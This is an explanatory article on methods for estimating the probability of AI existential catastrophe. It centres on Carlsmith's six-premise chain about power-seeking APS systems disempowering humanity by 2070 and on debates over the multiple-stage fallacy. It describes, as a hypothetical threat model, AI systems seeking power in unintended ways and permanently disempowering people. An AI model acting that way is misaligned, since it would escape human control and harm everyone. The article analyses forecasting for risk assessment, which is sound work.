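# Multiplied premises and overall judgments in published estimates of AI existential risk

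## Two ways to reach a probability of AI catastrophe

Researchers and forecasters have published many estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects). Some split the catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Others state one probability for the whole event. A person who does both can get two different numbers, and people who think about forecasting disagree over which to trust more.

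### Six premises and a product

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked through one route to catastrophe step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In this scenario, people build AI systems that seek power, lose control of them, and end up permanently disempowered, all by 2070.

His premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent what gaining power over humans would lead to. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans in this sense, but it is not an APS system because its model covers only the board.

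| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
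| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, a figure he later revised upward. He gave reasons for most of the numbers, but admitted that he had not thought very much about the 95%. The 20% chance he gave to the Incentives premise being false mostly covers worlds in which collections of specialised systems do the valuable work and there is little need for an APS system. On Alignment difficulty, he expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build. He was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets,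 and he thought ordinary testing would catch many systems that behave badly. On Disempowerment, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of all humans losing control.

In the High-impact failures row, "given the rows above" means that Carlsmith's 65% assumes that APS systems exist, that there is good reason to build them, and that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones. In such a world, he expects less careful developers to deploy the dangerous systems and others to feel pressure to follow. He goes no higher than 65% mainly because he hopes smaller accidents will have served as warnings by then. His estimates imply a 20.8% chance that all three assumptions hold, and a 13.5% chance that the High-impact failures premise comes true as well.

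### Why multiplying is exact

The arithmetic rests on the chain rule of probability. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

On Carlsmith's numbers, APS systems become affordable in 650 of 1,000 equally likely futures. Strong incentives exist in 80% of those 650, which leaves 520, and alignment is difficult in his sense in 40% of the 520, which leaves 208. The remaining premises in the table reduce the count to 135, then 54, then 51. Each percentage applies only to the futures left after the previous step.

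The rule is exact because P(B given A) is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying it by P(A) therefore gives P(A and B), and the same cancellation works for every further event. The events don't need to be independent, as they would if a forecaster multiplied their unconditional probabilities. In forecasts of AI catastrophe, the events will hardly ever be independent.

If the six conditional probabilities are right, the probability that all six premises hold is 5.1%. Errors can come from the inputs, or from reading the product as the probability of a broader event than the one the premises describe.

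A chain is a list of steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to happen by the described route. Its stagewise product is the result of multiplying the probabilities assigned to the steps.

### Stating one number

An overall judgment gives a probability of catastrophe without multiplying the probabilities of separate premises. For example, Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. He accepts that an objection from moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) lowers the probability, but not to zero, and estimates that the risk over the next hundred years is roughly similar to the 10% that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2020.

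A judgment like this can draw on everything its author knows, including routes to disaster that nobody has written down. But a reader who disagrees with a bare 10% cannot easily tell where the disagreement lies. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's 5% is too low can go down his table and find the row they object to. He encourages readers with other forecasts of AI progress to put in their own figure for Timelines.

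Dividing Häggström's number by Carlsmith's also isn't very informative, because Häggström's 10% covers every kind of AI catastrophe over a century, while Carlsmith's 5.1% covers a single route and stops at 2070. A useful comparison uses estimates for the same event by the same date, preferably from the same person. Several groups have given estimates that allow this, including superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions.

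For such pairs the gap is a ratio:

gap = overall judgment ÷ stagewise product

Suppose a forecaster's answers to six premises multiply to 4%, but the same forecaster, asked directly about the final event, says 12%. The gap is this overall judgment divided by the product, which is 3 here. A gap above 1 means the overall judgment is higher than the product. If the overall judgment were 2%, lower than the product, the gap would be 0.5. Where a person multiplied first and then published a different final figure, that figure counts as the overall judgment. A ratio suits small probabilities better than a difference does, because a three-point rise from 1% to 4% quadruples the risk, while one from 50% to 53% barely changes it.

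### Two errors that push in opposite directions

One way to get such numbers wrong is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. A combination can never be more probable, because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) attribute the error to people judging by how representative a description seems. Extra detail can make a description more representative while making it less probable. "AI systems seize power after two companies race each other and skip their safety tests" may well sound likelier than "AI systems seize power", although it cannot be. Forecasters surveyed about AI have sometimes answered as if a combination could be more probable than one of its parts.

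Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and reasoning, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching too low a probability by listing many steps and multiplying estimates that are poorly conditioned on the earlier steps or not extreme enough. This is the opposite of the error in which added detail makes a story feel too likely.

Both errors nonetheless push the ratio of the overall judgment to the product above 1. Someone taken in by a vivid story gives too high an overall judgment, while someone who conditions badly gets too low a product. A ratio of 3 is therefore not enough to tell which number to correct. Relying on direct judgment doesn't solve the problem either, since, as Carlsmith points out, forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many conditions must hold for it to come true.

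### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) reconstructs the calculation. Silver described six "stages of doom", running roughly from holding the public's attention to assembling a majority for the convention, and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

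Yudkowsky saw several separate mistakes in estimates like this one. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his list, which comes to the following:

- Forecasters multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the spring of 2016 with the opinion of Trump he held in 2015, and not with the one he would hold after watching Trump win until March.
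- Even forecasters who know they must condition do not move far enough. Imagining that Trump has got through four stages changes a person's mind less than seeing him do it.
- Forecasters forget alternatives. There may be more than one way to reach a stage, so not everything on the list has to happen. Yudkowsky did not think this had played a critical role in Silver's case.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can drive anything towards zero. Someone who never goes above 80% will arrive at 26% after six stages and at 7% after twelve, whatever the event is.
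- A motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

The conditioning mistakes alone can change the result a lot. Suppose Silver had kept 50% for the first of the six stages and raised the later ones to 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, because a candidate who keeps surviving is evidently stronger than he looked. The product would have been 13%, about eight times what it is with 50% at every stage. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam make the same complaint about dependence and add a check based on the whole field. Seventeen candidates started the race, and each had to get through a similar set of stages. If each had a 2% chance, their chances would total only 34%, when the total should be 100% because somebody had to be the nominee.

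It is hard to compare forecasting methods using this episode, since Silver would probably have given a low number in August 2015 however he had arrived at it. A single surprise is also weak evidence against a 2% forecast, because 2% events do happen. Silver still blamed the forecast, writing "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake", as quoted by Grindley in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, an article in The Advocate. But it isn't clear that the six coin tosses were the mistake. Morris (2016), writing in Fortune, recalls that Silver and his team compared Trump to earlier flimsy candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, which is a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on dividing the race into stages. A month after the 2% forecast, his estimate had risen only to about 5%, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*.

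### A defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was a post by Kaufman himself, who had estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a person frozen at death is one day revived. Yudkowsky called it an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones went well, and had said so in a footnote. He saw only one serious route from freezing to revival, so there were no alternatives worth adding. He was not a motivated sceptic either, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability must be for him to sign up.

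Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine that several surprising things have happened and to absorb what they would have taught you, and he took this as a reason to trust such estimates less. He also conceded that his first version had so many catch-all entries for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. Yudkowsky had described both kinds of error, and Kaufman thought care could handle the second.

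In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities to answer a different question: how likely is it that AI able to do nearly all valuable human work cheaply will exist by 2043? They got 0.4%, which was lower than their intuition before they started, and asked whether their framework was a trick. They warn against forgetting alternatives and against using unconditional probabilities as if they were conditional, and they cite Silver's sixth coin toss as a likely example of the second error. As a test, they applied the same framework to the year 2100 and got 41%. A long chain therefore need not produce a tiny number, provided that most of its factors are near 100%. The test doesn't settle whether the factors for 2043 were too low, since the same two people supplied both sets.

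Kaufman's broader argument for multiplying was that businesses do it all the time. To estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something, they estimate each step from arrival to purchase and multiply. He thought this worked much better than guessing the final rate, though he gave no figures. A business can also count how many visitors pass each step and correct its estimates, which nobody can do for the steps to an AI catastrophe. Still, he was right that Silver and cryonics made a very small sample, and he wrote that one would want many more examples to find out whether breaking a question into stages tends to help or hurt.

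## Why a product and an overall judgment can differ

A forecaster might picture a two-step route to catastrophe and give each step a 50% probability, for a product of 25%. If asked how likely the catastrophe is, with no mention of steps, the same forecaster might answer 40%, which is 1.6 times the product.

The two numbers could differ for at least three reasons. The forecaster may know of other routes to the outcome that add 15 percentage points, in which case both numbers are right. The second step may be 80% likely once the first has happened, in which case the product should have been 40%. Or a persuasive story may have inflated the direct answer, and 25% is right. The table lists these and three other cases. Any number not mentioned in the last column is correct.

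| Source of the gap | Product | Overall judgment | Gap | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes outside the chain add 15 points | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | Nothing |
| The second step gets 50%, but is 80% likely after the first | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | The product |
| A vivid story adds 15 points | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | The overall judgment |
| Six steps that each deserve 95% get 85% | 38% | 74% | 1.9 | The product |
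| One step deserves 50% and gets it, the other deserves 0.1% and gets 5% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 0.02 | The product |
| The forecaster copies the product | 25% | 25% | 1 | Impossible to tell |

### Catastrophes that skip a step

If the steps together guarantee the catastrophe, as Carlsmith's six premises do, then

P(catastrophe) = P(all steps) + P(catastrophe without all steps)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) divides existential risk in a similar way, into the part that involves a specified AI-related catastrophe and the part that doesn't. Its example of the second part is a gradual, permanent loss of human power without any single disaster. It gives no numbers for either part.

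Since neither term can be negative, a coherent overall judgment is never lower than the product. A gap below 1 for the same event therefore always means that the person's numbers conflict. *My P(doom) is 17.42%, here's why* assigns probabilities to eleven claims that contradict AI doom, calculates a 37.5% risk from them, then adjusts that figure downward as far too high. This adjustment implies that at least one of the eleven probabilities was wrong.

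Omitted routes alone may explain a gap above 1, but they can explain a large gap only if they account for most of the risk. If a share s of the total risk lies outside the chain, the gap is 1 ÷ (1 − s). The gap is 2 if half the risk lies outside the chain, 3 if two thirds does, and 10 if 90% does.

Carlsmith gave a rough idea of how much of the risk comes from cases where a premise is false in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented his report. He thought that nearly any catastrophe from power-seeking AI would satisfy his last three premises, and that Timelines assumed fairly little. That leaves Incentives and Alignment difficulty as the premises most likely to be false when a catastrophe still happens. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, or accidentally deploy a dangerous one that never looked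 attractive to deploy. He didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk, so on his view including them would at most roughly double the product.

This ceiling applies only to the risk from power-seeking AI, which he was forecasting. The remainder can be much larger for a wider event. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities and got 2.6% for extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI. According to a reply by the alignment researcher Max Harms, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the blogger also gave 8% to catastrophe from people misusing AI. If the two risks don't overlap, they total 10.6%, which is about four times the product but consistent with it.

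*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how adding routes can also lead to an overestimate. Ten separate routes that each deserve 0.2% add 2 percentage points to the total. Assigning each route 1% instead, which hardly feels bolder, adds 10 points. According to the essay, people rarely do this sum explicitly. They are more likely to call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit.

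### Steps judged as if the earlier ones had not happened

Suppose a forecaster finds two views of AI equally plausible. On the pessimistic view, each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening, whatever has happened before. On the optimistic view, each has a 20% chance. Before any step has happened, the forecaster therefore gives each one a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%.

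But once the first step has happened, the pessimistic view is 80% likely to be right, because the step was four times as likely under that view. The second step then has a 68% chance (80% of 80%, plus 20% of 20%). By the same reasoning, the later steps get about 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. The product of all six is 13%, eight times the result of treating each step afresh. This forecaster's initial probability for each step can be correct, and the whole error comes from not updating it as earlier steps happen.

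Silver's Trump forecast had a similar weakness. After Trump had passed four of the six stages, Silver's figures still implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky split the 74% into roughly 90% for collecting the remaining delegates and 80% for then winning the convention, and remarked how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market. The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, since traders in the spring of 2016 knew much more than that Trump had survived four stages.

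A comment under Yudkowsky's essay shows how hard it can be to condition probabilities properly. Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics works included about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did go well, one natural explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, in which case somebody would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter doubted that anyone could account for explanations like this across some thirty separate probabilities, even with the right intentions.

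Dependence between steps can also make the product too high. An AI accident that costs a trillion dollars might frighten governments into acting, which would make the next step less likely. If two steps each look 50% likely, but the second drops to 30% once the first has happened, the chance of both is 15%, rather than the 25% that comes from multiplying the original estimates. The steps in most AI risk chains probably make each other more likely on balance, but a visible disaster in the middle of any chain gives people a chance to react.

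### Numbers kept away from 0% and 100%

In the table's fourth row, the forecaster understands the steps and conditions on them, but never assigns any of them more than 85%. If all six steps should be at 95%, the product is then 38% instead of 74%. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay argued over whether this is underconfidence or overconfidence. It is both, since step probabilities too close to 50% pull the product too far toward zero.

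Psychologists have long found that people's estimates avoid the extremes, and Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain this by random noise. In their model, a person judges how common an event is by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with some small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

P + d − 2dP

The formula leaves a probability of 50% unchanged and moves all others towards 50%. With d at 5%, a true 95% becomes 90.5%, and six probabilities of 90.5% multiply to 55%.

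At the other end of the scale, the same noise turns a true 0.1% into about 5.1%, an error of roughly fiftyfold. The error in one such step can outweigh the errors in all the others. If five steps have a true probability of 95% and one has a true probability of 0.1%, their true product is about 0.08%, but the noisy estimates give 3.1%, some forty times too much. A long list of steps can therefore give a product that is far too high, rather than too low, if one step is close to impossible and the forecaster is reluctant to say so.

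If we treat Carlsmith's six probabilities as noisy averages with d at 5% and solve the formula for P, their product rises from 5.1% to 5.6%. The correction is small because four of the six lie between 40% and 65%, where this kind of noise has little effect. The calculation is only an illustration, because Costello and Watts exclude conditional probabilities from their model and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI takeover by counting remembered cases.

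When each factor in a chain is a chance of survival, reluctance to give extreme probabilities raises the estimate of doom. Harms gives the example of somebody who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and who settles on 99% for a distant year such as 2093 because it feels reasonable. Using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance of doom over the century, while using 99.9% gives just under 10%. Few people could say whether they believe 99% or 99.9% is right for 2093.

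Noise also inflates sums. In the model, separate estimates of n mutually exclusive parts of an event add up, on average, to (n − 1) × d more than the estimate of the whole event. With ten routes and d at 5%, the excess is 45 percentage points. A forecaster who tries to correct a low product by listing the missing routes and adding up their estimated probabilities could easily end up with a larger error.

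### A good story, or a copied number

The best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy concerns a woman called Linda, whose description suggests liberal views. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) recounts that, of 142 people who had to choose, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

That paper also reports that, in the experiments it reviews, people on average rated a combination more than 10 points above its less likely part only when that part was fairly improbable (below 40%) and the other part was probable (above 70%). Noise alone doesn't easily explain this. In the simplest version of Costello and Watts's model, chance may put a combination above its part in individual answers, but the averages should stay in the right order. The likelier part seems to make the whole more plausible. Stories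 about AI often combine likely and unlikely parts too. Carlsmith, for instance, gave 40% to Disempowerment and 95% to the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

One critic in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft report wrote that the world simply looked to him like one in which power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe by 2070, and that 95% confidence in the opposite "seems like an awful lot of confidence". He added that an obvious reply was that the catastrophe might seem likely to him because of a conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith was open to the 5% estimate being too low or too high. He didn't find the strangeness of such confidence a forceful argument, and wanted to look at the evidence for the particular claim.

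A forecaster in the same discussion thought that splitting up questions helps in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen and read too much into suggestive events, such as an altercation that could lead to a war. Going through the steps between the altercation and the war usually lowers the estimate. If the same habit affects judgments about AI, part of a gap above 1 is overestimation that the chain of premises has corrected. But wars have happened often enough for forecasters to learn that they overestimate the chance of one, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

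The last problem is that a product and an overall judgment can agree because one was derived from the other. If a person multiplies six numbers, gets 4% and gives 4% as their overall view, they have made only one estimate, and the agreement is no evidence that the factors are right. The same is true if they began with a feeling of about 4% and adjusted the factors until the product matched. An overall judgment that starts from the product and moves a little is only slightly more informative, since someone who has just calculated 4% is unlikely to end up at 30%. Close agreement is reassuring only when the person made the two judgments separately.

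### A check that needs no outcome

Readers can't tell from the direction or size of a gap between the product and the overall judgment whether bad conditioning or a vivid story caused it, as the table's second and third rows show. Finding an error from the numbers alone would be useful, because nobody can check these estimates against how often existential catastrophes happen.

The probability that all the steps in a chain happen cannot exceed the smallest factor, because every factor is at most 100%. Carlsmith's smallest factor is 40%, so anyone who accepts his six numbers but puts the chance of all six premises at 45% has made a mistake, regardless of what happens later.

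The test also works for a forecaster who estimated a step without assuming the earlier ones had happened. A combination is never more probable than any of its parts, so that omission alone can't cause a failure. If a forecaster gives one step 30% and the whole chain 35%, either the 30% is too low or the 35% is too high for some other reason, and an attractive story is an obvious possible cause.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies rules of this kind to forecasts by AI models. For example, if P implies Q, the probability of P must not exceed the probability of Q. Another rule is that the probabilities of P and Q must add up to the same total as the probabilities of "P or Q" and "P and Q". Researchers can check forecasts against these rules long before the outcomes are known.

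Passing the test shows much less than failing it. The forecaster with two 50% steps and an overall judgment of 40% passes, and so would someone who gave six steps 50% each and put the whole chain at 45%, almost 29 times the product. The test also applies only to estimates of the chain itself. A direct estimate of AI catastrophe in general can coherently exceed the smallest factor if there is enough risk outside the chain.

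### Is multiplying at fault?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has joked that there is also a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule of probability is false. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people make errors when they apply the rule, but says the errors are treating optional stages as required and conditioning badly, not using several stages in itself.

Byrnes also gives an example of why it matters what a forecaster conditions on. Suppose a team that develops AI has run into three problems and fixed each one after noticing it. He would expect the team to be less likely to prevent a fourth, because it has a record of noticing problems late. A team that had prevented each problem from arising would deserve a little more hope. Both teams "got through" three problems, so a forecaster who conditions only on that phrase doesn't know whether the next probability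 should go up or down.

Byrnes is right that the formula is exact, but it can still produce poor estimates if people get its inputs wrong in the same direction each time, as Yudkowsky alleges they do.

A writer who goes by aront addresses this allegation in an essay on the forum LessWrong, arguing that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, mainly because the steps depend on one another. The writer thinks omitted routes matter less than people usually claim. He or she is about 75% confident that these claims are largely correct, but admits to having seen no good evidence that staged estimates come out low in practice.

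On omitted routes, aront argues that the conclusion usually implies most of the premises. Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, but an AI takeover is unlikely in most of those with a false premise. This fits Carlsmith's guess that takeovers with a false premise make up at most about half of the risk. The argument is weaker for Alignment difficulty, which aront treats as an exception because humanity might lose control to a large system of AIs that are each well aligned. The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of AI catastrophe, because the risk from misuse alone can be several times the product, as it was in Bentham's Bulldog's estimate.

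As evidence that the steps are dependent, aront correlates the answers that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for each pair of his premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 are positive. If each sign were an independent coin toss, two or fewer would be negative only about 0.4% of the time. But as aront says, the correlations aren't independent, so that figure deserves almost no trust.

The correlations are between people. They suggest that a reviewer who is pessimistic about one premise tends to be pessimistic about the others, which would be true even if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly. The correlations matter more to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Like the forecaster with two views of AI, this reader should move towards the pessimistic reviewers each time a premise turns out to be true.

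aront's more interesting argument is similar. People often base their estimate of AI risk on somebody else's belief that it is high. When the early steps come true, that person has been right several times and deserves more trust about the next step, even from someone who still can't follow their reasoning. In the same way, a trader who has lost money betting against the market three days in a row should hesitate on the fourth, however good the new bet looks.

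How far a reader should move toward the pessimist's view after a step comes true depends on how surprising the step was. Suppose the reader starts with even odds between a sceptic and a pessimist. If the sceptic gave the step 80% and the pessimist gave it 90%, the odds shift only to 53 to 47 in the pessimist's favour. If the sceptic gave it 20% and the pessimist 80%, they shift to 80 to 20. In a chain like Carlsmith's, the shift should be small after Timelines and Incentives, which he expected to come true anyway, and larger after Alignment difficulty, to which he gave 40%.

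The essay also offers a theorem about logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. If a simple procedure keeps producing statements and the reasoner assumes that all of them so far are true, the probability it assigns to the next one approaches 100% as the list grows without end. The theorem illustrates well how a reasoner can learn to trust a source without understanding it. But it doesn't establish how much to raise the sixth factor in a list of six, and it isn't evidence that people condition badly, because it concerns a reasoner that conditions well.

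In an exchange with Harms, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but replied that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages, and wrote that "Errors are possible in both directions". Harms answered that saying so doesn't protect anyone from the fallacy. He objected especially to taking "the outside view" on each step, because a forecaster at a late step is already imagining one very specific world. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the framing of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what must go right to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and Eli thinks this may push estimates down.

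Carlsmith doubted that such arguments about method explain much of the disagreement. He expected people who reject his bottom line to dispute his probabilities or name scenarios that the premises leave out, rather than roughly accept the probabilities and object only to multiplying them. Harms does both. He names gradual disempowerment and misuse as omitted routes, and he goes through the blogger's stages one at a time, including a 70% chance that ordinary training will prevent catastrophic misalignment by default. If that figure were 30% and the other four stayed the same, the blogger's 2.6% would become 6%.

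## Carlsmith's own product and the adjustments he made to it

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy when he published his 5%. Just before stating the six probabilities, he cites Yudkowsky and Kaufman and lists three of the problems Yudkowsky had described: failing to condition properly on earlier premises, being reluctant to give very high probabilities, and overlooking ways to reach the conclusion without one of the premises.

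Carlsmith accepts that his premises miss some routes and so give a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. He suggests adding a little to the result. He also wrote an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, to counter reluctance to give very high probabilities and possibly poor conditioning. The appendix includes versions about avoiding catastrophe, in case the talk of doom was affecting his answers. He admits that both biases could remain.

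Carlsmith kept multiplying probabilities despite these concerns. He argues that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some events really do depend on many things.

He also had two doubts that pushed the other way. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are generally wrong. Also, the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were unusually worried about it. He tried, "hazily", to allow for these doubts in the six probabilities.

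Carlsmith doesn't say how much he lowered his probabilities, but reducing each of the six by a tenth of its value would cut their product by almost half. The 5.1% may therefore already be well below what the arguments alone would have given him. A reader who lowers it again because the scenario sounds too specific may be counting the same doubt twice.

### One or two points for other routes

After multiplying, Carlsmith writes that he would probably raise the result "by a percentage point or two" to cover power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit all the premises. His examples include systems that seek power without having all the features of an APS system, systems that somebody builds out of curiosity, and accidental deployment.

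The two percentage points Carlsmith adds allow for routes outside the chain, but they don't correct for any bias in the six numbers. For example, if 40% was too low for Alignment difficulty, that error remains after the addition.

The addition raises his estimate from 5% to 6% or 7%, so the gap is a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. Between about a sixth and two sevenths of the total risk then comes from outside the chain of premises, well below the half he later named as a rough maximum. He didn't put much weight on the addition, which he called "especially unprincipled", and he kept 5% as the headline figure.

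Carlsmith's extra points leave out cases where AI gives the wrong people power and cases where misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. His total for AI risk would have to include both, but he gives no number for them.

A gap of 1.2 to 1.4 is also small compared with how much the product varies. In the forum discussion of the draft, Carlsmith reported that trying low and high values for all the premises gave him results from about 0.1% to about 40%. (If all six premises were equally probable, each would need a probability of about 32% to give 0.1% and about 86% to give 40%.) Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day.

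### Three premises instead of six

The appendix contains three reformulations. The table sets them beside the original.

| Version | Probabilities, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises, ending in catastrophe (the original) | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | About 5% risk |
| Three premises, ending in catastrophe | 65%, 35%, 20% | About 5% risk |
| Six premises, each a way to avoid it | 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60%, 5% | About 95% chance of avoiding it |
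| Three premises, each a way to avoid it | 35%, 65%, 80% | About 95% chance of avoiding it |

The three-premise chain keeps Timelines at 65%, drops Incentives, and lowers Alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%. Carlsmith explains that without strong incentives, a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. The last premise combines the other three original premises into the claim that deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity and that this is an existential catastrophe. He gives that 20%.

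The short chain has half as many premises, but before rounding it gives 4.55%, slightly less than the original 5.1%. If reluctance to give high probabilities had been lowering the original product, the short chain should have given a higher one.

Strictly speaking, these two results conflict. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the short chain can't be less likely than the long one. The conflict comes from the short chain's last premise, which Carlsmith put at 20%. It merges High-impact failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, which multiply to 24.7% in the original. On his numbers, strong incentives exist in about 91% of the futures where alignment is difficult, so those futures alone should bring the merged premise to nearly 23%. The difference hardly matters when he is rounding to the nearest 5%. If he had given the last premise 25%, the short chain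 would have come to 5.7%.

Similar results across the versions aren't strong evidence that the original estimate was unbiased, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and says he tried to make his probabilities consistent. He found the cross-check somewhat helpful but doubted that it reduced bias much. A better test would be to ask people who had never seen the long chain of premises to assign probabilities to the short one.

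The versions about avoiding catastrophe need a different calculation, because each premise describes a separate way to avoid it. Consider 1,000 possible futures under the three-premise version. In 350 of them, nobody can build APS systems affordably. In 65% of the other 650, building aligned systems isn't much harder than building dangerous but attractive ones, which leaves about 228. In 80% of those, misaligned systems never disempower humanity to a catastrophic degree. Catastrophe happens in the remaining 46 or so, the same 4.55% as before.

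The result had to be the same, since every figure in these versions is 100% minus the matching figure in the catastrophe version. The rewording could have revealed something only if Carlsmith had judged the premises again and reached different figures.

These versions also don't address Eli's complaint that the argument should ask how to reach lasting safety. In his appendix, Carlsmith counts a future in which nobody can build APS systems by 2070 as an escape, but humanity might face the same danger in 2071.

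Carlsmith also considered splitting the argument into many more premises, to bring out requirements that are implicit in the six. He thought this could be valuable but didn't attempt it.

### Rob Bensinger's objection

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, objected that 95% confidence was excessive in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* two days after Carlsmith posted it. Raising the risk estimate by a point or two didn't satisfy him, since that still left about 94% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen. His first guess was that the multiple-stage fallacy explained why his estimate and Carlsmith's were so far apart.

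Carlsmith replied that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires, and that he didn't think giving up decomposition was a solution. He pointed to the appendix as a first step, but conceded that it doesn't help someone who thinks the premises leave out important scenarios.

Bensinger also quoted a passage from *Hero Licensing* in which Yudkowsky says that anyone who multiplies four factors has effectively answered "no" to most real-world questions in advance, and that adjusting the result upwards to compensate isn't worth the trouble.

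The objection that people understate the probability of steps they believe are nearly certain applies better to a list of six or ten steps than to Carlsmith's short chain, which has only three premises and still comes out below 5%. The result is low because he gave two of the premises probabilities of 35% and 20%. Those may be bad estimates, but they don't look like reluctance to call a step nearly certain. A critic who thinks the result is too low has to argue that alignment is harder than Carlsmith thought, or that misaligned systems are more dangerous.

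Bensinger's own numbers suggest that he did disagree with Carlsmith about the substance. He considered a case where the first AI systems to match top human thinkers in at least two unrelated hard sciences are about as opaque as the AI of 2020, and nothing has already upended the world order. In that case, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 95%. Carlsmith's premises imply 7.9% once APS systems are feasible. The two conditions aren't the same, as Bensinger acknowledged, and feasibility is weaker than actually having the systems. But the estimates differ about twelvefold even though both men assumed that very capable AI was at least feasible.

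He also asked Carlsmith what evidence would take him above 6%, since the evidence so far had not. Carlsmith answered that he would go higher if the considerations against his premises weakened, if a field as large and well established as climate science reached much higher estimates with models of similar quality, or if people with a record of foreseeing such catastrophes decades ahead gave estimates above 5%.

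Carlsmith resisted the idea that a sound method must give a high probability to whatever turns out to be true. If Bob has been wrong in 99 out of 100 predictions, for example, it is reasonable to doubt his next one, even if it turns out to be right.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed with a related remark by Bensinger that a 5% probability of disaster is no less extreme than 95%. He replied that most events as specific as "humans build an AI that permanently disempowers them" don't happen. People take this possibility seriously because of a particular argument, and he thought that argument needed several separate things to be true.

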